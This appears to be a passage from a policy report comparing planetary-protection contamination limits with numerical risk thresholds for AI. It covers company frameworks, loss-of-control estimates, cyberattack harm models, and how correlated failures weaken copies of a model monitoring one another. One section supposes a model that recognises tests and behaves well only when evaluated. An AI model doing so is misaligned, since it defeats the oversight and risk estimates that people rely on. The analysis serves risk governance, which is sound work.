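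Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to develop or release a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies choose the acceptable level themselves but must do so beforehand. Choosing beforehand prevents them from relaxing the criteria when a release is due, but two companies can still accept very different risks.

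AI companies' safety frameworks contain few probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 0 percent on whether it expressed its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI's reliance on capability thresholds with the explicit probabilities used in aviation and nuclear power.

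*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how three leading developers approached cyber thresholds in July 2026. OpenAI's threshold applied to a model that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much harm a model added. Anthropic had never set a threshold and had dropped its cyber category in February. The same model could therefore require new safeguards at one company and not at another.

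A voluntary American scheme may add common standards. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 (Sputnik, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). As of early December, the White House had not said whether they will contain numerical risk limits. A common probability limit seems unlikely, because the accord leaves companies to set up their own controls (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*, 2026).

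### A Compton constant and a price for cyberattacks

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students called for calculating the probability that humans would lose control of an AI far more capable than they are. Their paper *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) names this probability the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark's own estimate for AI was 90 percent. He wanted several companies to agree on one method of calculation and thought their agreement would create political pressure to act on the result.

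The figure for the bomb is uncertain. Tegmark's group put Compton's estimate below 3 in 100,000 and called the story apocryphal. The press report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives it as slightly less than one in three million, citing a 1959 interview. The two differ by a factor of about 90. Either way, the number was an estimate, and it became an acceptable risk only because officials went ahead with the test.

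Tegmark's group studied a method in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The constant gives the risk from one attempt at this, so the total risk grows with each attempt, as the risk of contamination does with each mission to Mars. If developers made one attempt a month, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of permanently losing control, the chance of losing control within ten years would be about 11 percent.

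Anterola and colleagues tried to put a number on a less extreme harm. For each type of cyberattack, they calculated

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

with and without AI, and added up the differences. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. With their central inputs, a model capable of complete attacks would need safeguards that cut its exposure to misuse to about 1.5 percent of what open public access would allow. Only then would the added harm fall to $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion.

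If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the same inputs give an added harm of about $13 billion, so public access would still far exceed the benchmark. But the model is rough. Anterola's group chose the other inputs themselves, as illustrations, and the evidence was weakest on how well restricted access keeps criminals out. The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB-53, which applies it to a single incident, so a model could add $67 billion a year in harm through 67,000 frauds of $1 million each without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

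The group found too little evidence to propose a defensible number for biological weapons. This is the AI risk most like planetary contamination, since both involve a rare release of a living organism with unknown consequences.

### Comparing the calculations step by step

None of these AI proposals appears to cite planetary protection as a precedent. The International Center for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws on nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Fisher's *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity* comes closest, discussing the quarantine of the Apollo 11 astronauts alongside the first nuclear test and present dangers such as AI, but it proposes no numerical limit. The comparison below is therefore original.

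| Step | Planetary protection | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event limited | A live microbe reaches a habitable place, or a particle escapes | Many deaths, large economic damage or loss of control |
| Causal chain | Microbes aboard, survival, impact, release, growth | Attempts, success at each stage of an attack, harm per success |
| Measurable inputs | Spore counts, resistance to heat, flight paths | Past losses, test results, patterns of use |
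| Stand-in measure | Spores that grow on a plate | Tasks that a model completes in a test |
| Division of the total | Shares for nations, missions and parts of a spacecraft | No agreed shares |
| Proof of compliance | Swabs or a risk model, with review by the agency | The company's own tests, sometimes with outside auditors |

Defining the event that a limit applies to is difficult in both fields, and even specialists can confuse one event with another. Pedersen and colleagues described the one-in-ten-thousand limit as a limit on the probability of growth, although their calculation applies it to the whole chain of events. An AI developer could follow JUICE's engineers and limit the probability of an earlier event, such as the theft of its model. But this would limit only the harm from theft, and paying customers can misuse a model too. Limiting an earlier event works best when every route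 to the harm includes that event.

The causal chains look alike because both multiply a number of opportunities by a series of probabilities. Anterola and colleagues avoided one fault of the Europa calculation of 2000 by defining each stage's chance of success as conditional on success at the earlier stages. Their values are less well supported than their formula, because the values come from a study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies and are used as placeholders for a different attack, the takeover of a whole corporate network.

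The group's stand-in measure was a simulated corporate network that a model has to break into in 32 steps. The result depends on the procedure, as a spore count does. Raising the amount of text a model could work with from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes within the standard allowance might finish with a larger one, just as a microbe that forms no colony in 72 hours might form one later.

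The proposed threshold, like the Viking-based spore limit, comes from what existing systems had done. The group would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack, since none had done so before 2026. They wrote that this requirement would hold even if their estimates of harm changed.

Anterola and colleagues did not want their threshold to depend on one lucky run, so they proposed applying it only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success in any number of attempts meets this condition, so the rule does not achieve its purpose. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 percent would achieve it, since with ten attempts and 95 percent confidence that takes two successes.

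Failures are also hard to interpret. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten clean landings would give the same weak bound for Mars. The group listed such models' success rates as below 5 percent. Ten failures alone don't show that, though it may well be right, because on average these models completed only a third to a half of the steps.

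Proof of compliance is only meaningful if some authority can reject it. Before Apollo 11, the US Public Health Service wanted a stricter quarantine than NASA had planned, and it could refuse to let contaminated astronauts into the country. NASA agreed to build an expensive quarantine facility on the recovery ship. No authority has comparable power to enforce a shared AI threshold. Anterola's group points out that SB-53 penalizes a company only for breaking its own framework. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells AI audits and has an interest in the answer.

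### Dividing one limit among developers and copies

Suppose that governments agreed to keep the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 1,000 over ten years. The figure is purely illustrative and borrows COSPAR's programme limit for Mars. If five developers had equal shares, each would be allowed

0.001 ÷ (5 × 10) = 0.00002

or one in 50,000 per year. If ten more developers entered the market, either everyone's share would fall by two-thirds or the total risk would triple. A developer that published its model for anyone to download would need a different rule, because people could go on using the model long after the year in which its share applied.

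Each developer then has to apply its share to a model that runs as many identical copies. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and any one of them could cause the disaster. If their failures are independent, each copy's yearly risk must be at most 2 in a billion.

But identical copies probably fail for the same reasons. The same average risk could come from a one-in-a-million chance that the model has a hidden flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-500 chance that each copy causes a disaster that year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about one in a million, well below the developer's share. As with Viking's microbes, assuming independence overestimates this chance. If the flaw does exist, though, about 20 copies would cause disasters in the same year, and a limit on the chance of "at least one" doesn't account for how many occur.

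Dependence becomes much more dangerous when a developer uses copies to check one another. Suppose a disaster happens only if one copy makes a serious error and two others, acting as monitors, miss it. Each copy fails on one task in 1,000 in tests, and the developer runs 10,000 high-stakes tasks a year.

| Share of each copy's failures common to all three | Chance of disaster per task | Chance per year | Multiple of the developer's share |
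|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 percent | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1,000 | about 50 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 100,000 | about 9.5 percent | about 4,800 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | above 99.99 percent | about 50,000 |

In the second row, only one failure in 10,000 is common to all three copies, yet this developer would use up the world's ten-year allowance in one year. Each copy's failure rate is the same in every row, so the developer could not tell which row applies by testing copies one at a time. It would have to test all three on the same tasks, or use monitors with a different design. For the same reason, NASA requires dissimilar barriers for Mars samples. Models from different companies may be more alike than they seem if the companies trained them on much of the same data.

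### Why the precedent may not carry over

An AI model can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently, a problem that does not arise when counting spores. Suppose a model behaves safely in 30,000 tests. If it would behave the same way in ordinary use, this supports a failure rate below one in 10,000. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the model behaves well only in tests, and it would then fail on one ordinary task in ten, that possibility alone adds one in 1,000 to the estimated chance of failure per task. More tests of the same kind would not reduce this added risk, just as refining a calculation does not remove the risk that the analysis itself is wrong.

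AI abilities also change faster than most planetary protection estimates have. In Anterola and colleagues' comparison, the best November 2025 result on the simulated network averaged 11 of 32 steps, with no complete attacks in 15 attempts. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed six of ten attempted attacks in its most recent evaluation. A limit for Mars can apply to a spacecraft for 50 years because the number of microbes aboard at launch is fixed, but an estimate for an AI system may be out of date within months. Users can also make the system more capable after its release by giving it better tools or more computing time.

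Competition gives developers a reason to interpret a limit loosely. Koessler and colleagues suggested measuring how much a model increases risk, but warned that the result depends on whether the baseline includes competitors' models. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models, and access to any one of them lets an attacker raise the chance of a disaster by one in 1,000. Each company could correctly report that withdrawing its model would barely change the risk, so none would exceed its limit, even though together they had added the full one in 1,000. Space agencies also compete, but they have shared COSPAR's limits since the 1960s, and sterilizing a lander does not usually lose them customers.

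The two risks also harm different people. Forward contamination mainly damages research, and scientists largely set the limits that protect it. An AI disaster could kill people who had no say in the decision and received little of the benefit. Fisher cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument that lawsuits cannot deter a catastrophe if nobody is left to sue. This is a good reason for governments, rather than developers, to choose the acceptable risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to do so. Limits on samples from Mars are a closer precedent in this respect because they also protect the public.

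### Where AI has better evidence

Unlike planetary contamination, which nobody has observed, computer misuse happens every day, and records of it help analysts estimate how often attacks occur and what they cost. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat that sum as a lower bound on the true losses.

Ordinary incidents are much less informative about catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a model from insurance in which harmful events occur at random and vary in size. In a simple version where sizes follow an exponential distribution and the average loss is $100 million, an event has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of costing more than $1 billion. With a Pareto distribution, which allows for more extreme events, the chance could be about 1 in 160 for the same average and a tail exponent of 1.5.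 Two analysts could therefore agree on how often incidents happen and their average cost, yet disagree by a factor of more than 130 about the chance of a catastrophe.

Another advantage is that AI developers can run an attack thousands of times in a simulated network, whereas planetary scientists cannot repeatedly release microbes on Mars to measure how often they contaminate it. Demonstrating a small probability still takes a lot of computation. Showing a success rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success. At 100 million tokens per attempt, one test of one model would use 3 trillion tokens.

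Developers can also use what they learn to withdraw a model that runs on their own computers or tighten its safeguards, but no one can clean a lander once it is on Mars. Developers lose this ability when they let people download the model or when someone steals it.

### The case for numbers and the objections

Anyone who sets a numerical threshold has to state how much harm they will accept. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to commentators who had neglected this principle when discussing AI. Outsiders can't tell whether a company follows the principle if it only calls a risk "low", but if it states probabilities, they can check whether it accepts a smaller chance of a million deaths than of a hundred.

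Numbers also make it possible to compare risks. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, so a launch company can reduce whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce. An AI company could do the same with cyberattacks and biological weapons if it measured both in expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues note that it could get this benefit from the estimates alone. With a limit, the company would also know when it has to stop.

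The main objection is that the precision would be false. Analysts cannot add up routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, and *Dark Speculation* identifies this as a major obstacle to regulating AI by risk. A rough number can still be informative, since the conclusion about public access holds across a tenfold range in the cost of cybercrime. A rough number would be much less useful for choosing between two forms of restricted access, because that answer depends on inputs nobody has measured. A sensible rule would compare the whole range of estimates with the limit and treat the question as unresolved if the range crosses it.

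Companies can also adjust the inputs. A threshold fixed in advance stops them from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but it gives them a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. Juno's project met its limit by adding a favourable factor, and an AI developer could similarly lower its estimate by claiming that its filters stop more criminals. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors who each estimate only one step, so that none can control the total. For biological weapons, one might estimate the chance of acquiring the organism and another the chance of releasing it. An AI developer could also agree to fix its risk model and inputs, as NASA did for Europa Clipper, but it would need to reopen the agreement every few months as its AI models improved.

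Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. This suits the present evidence, but a company could then exceed a threshold, note the result and release the model anyway. The researchers suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. The estimate would then have a definite consequence without dictating the final decision.

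Some campaigners would prohibit certain outcomes outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons and landmines, instead of setting limits on their probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this "red lines" approach to the view that some risks are intolerable at any level. A red line avoids arguments about whether one in 10,000 is acceptable, but inspectors still need a way to tell whether a developer has crossed it. The survey also notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons are too vague to enforce consistently. To apply a ban on such uplift, someone would have to decide how much help from a model is too much and how certain the test results must be.
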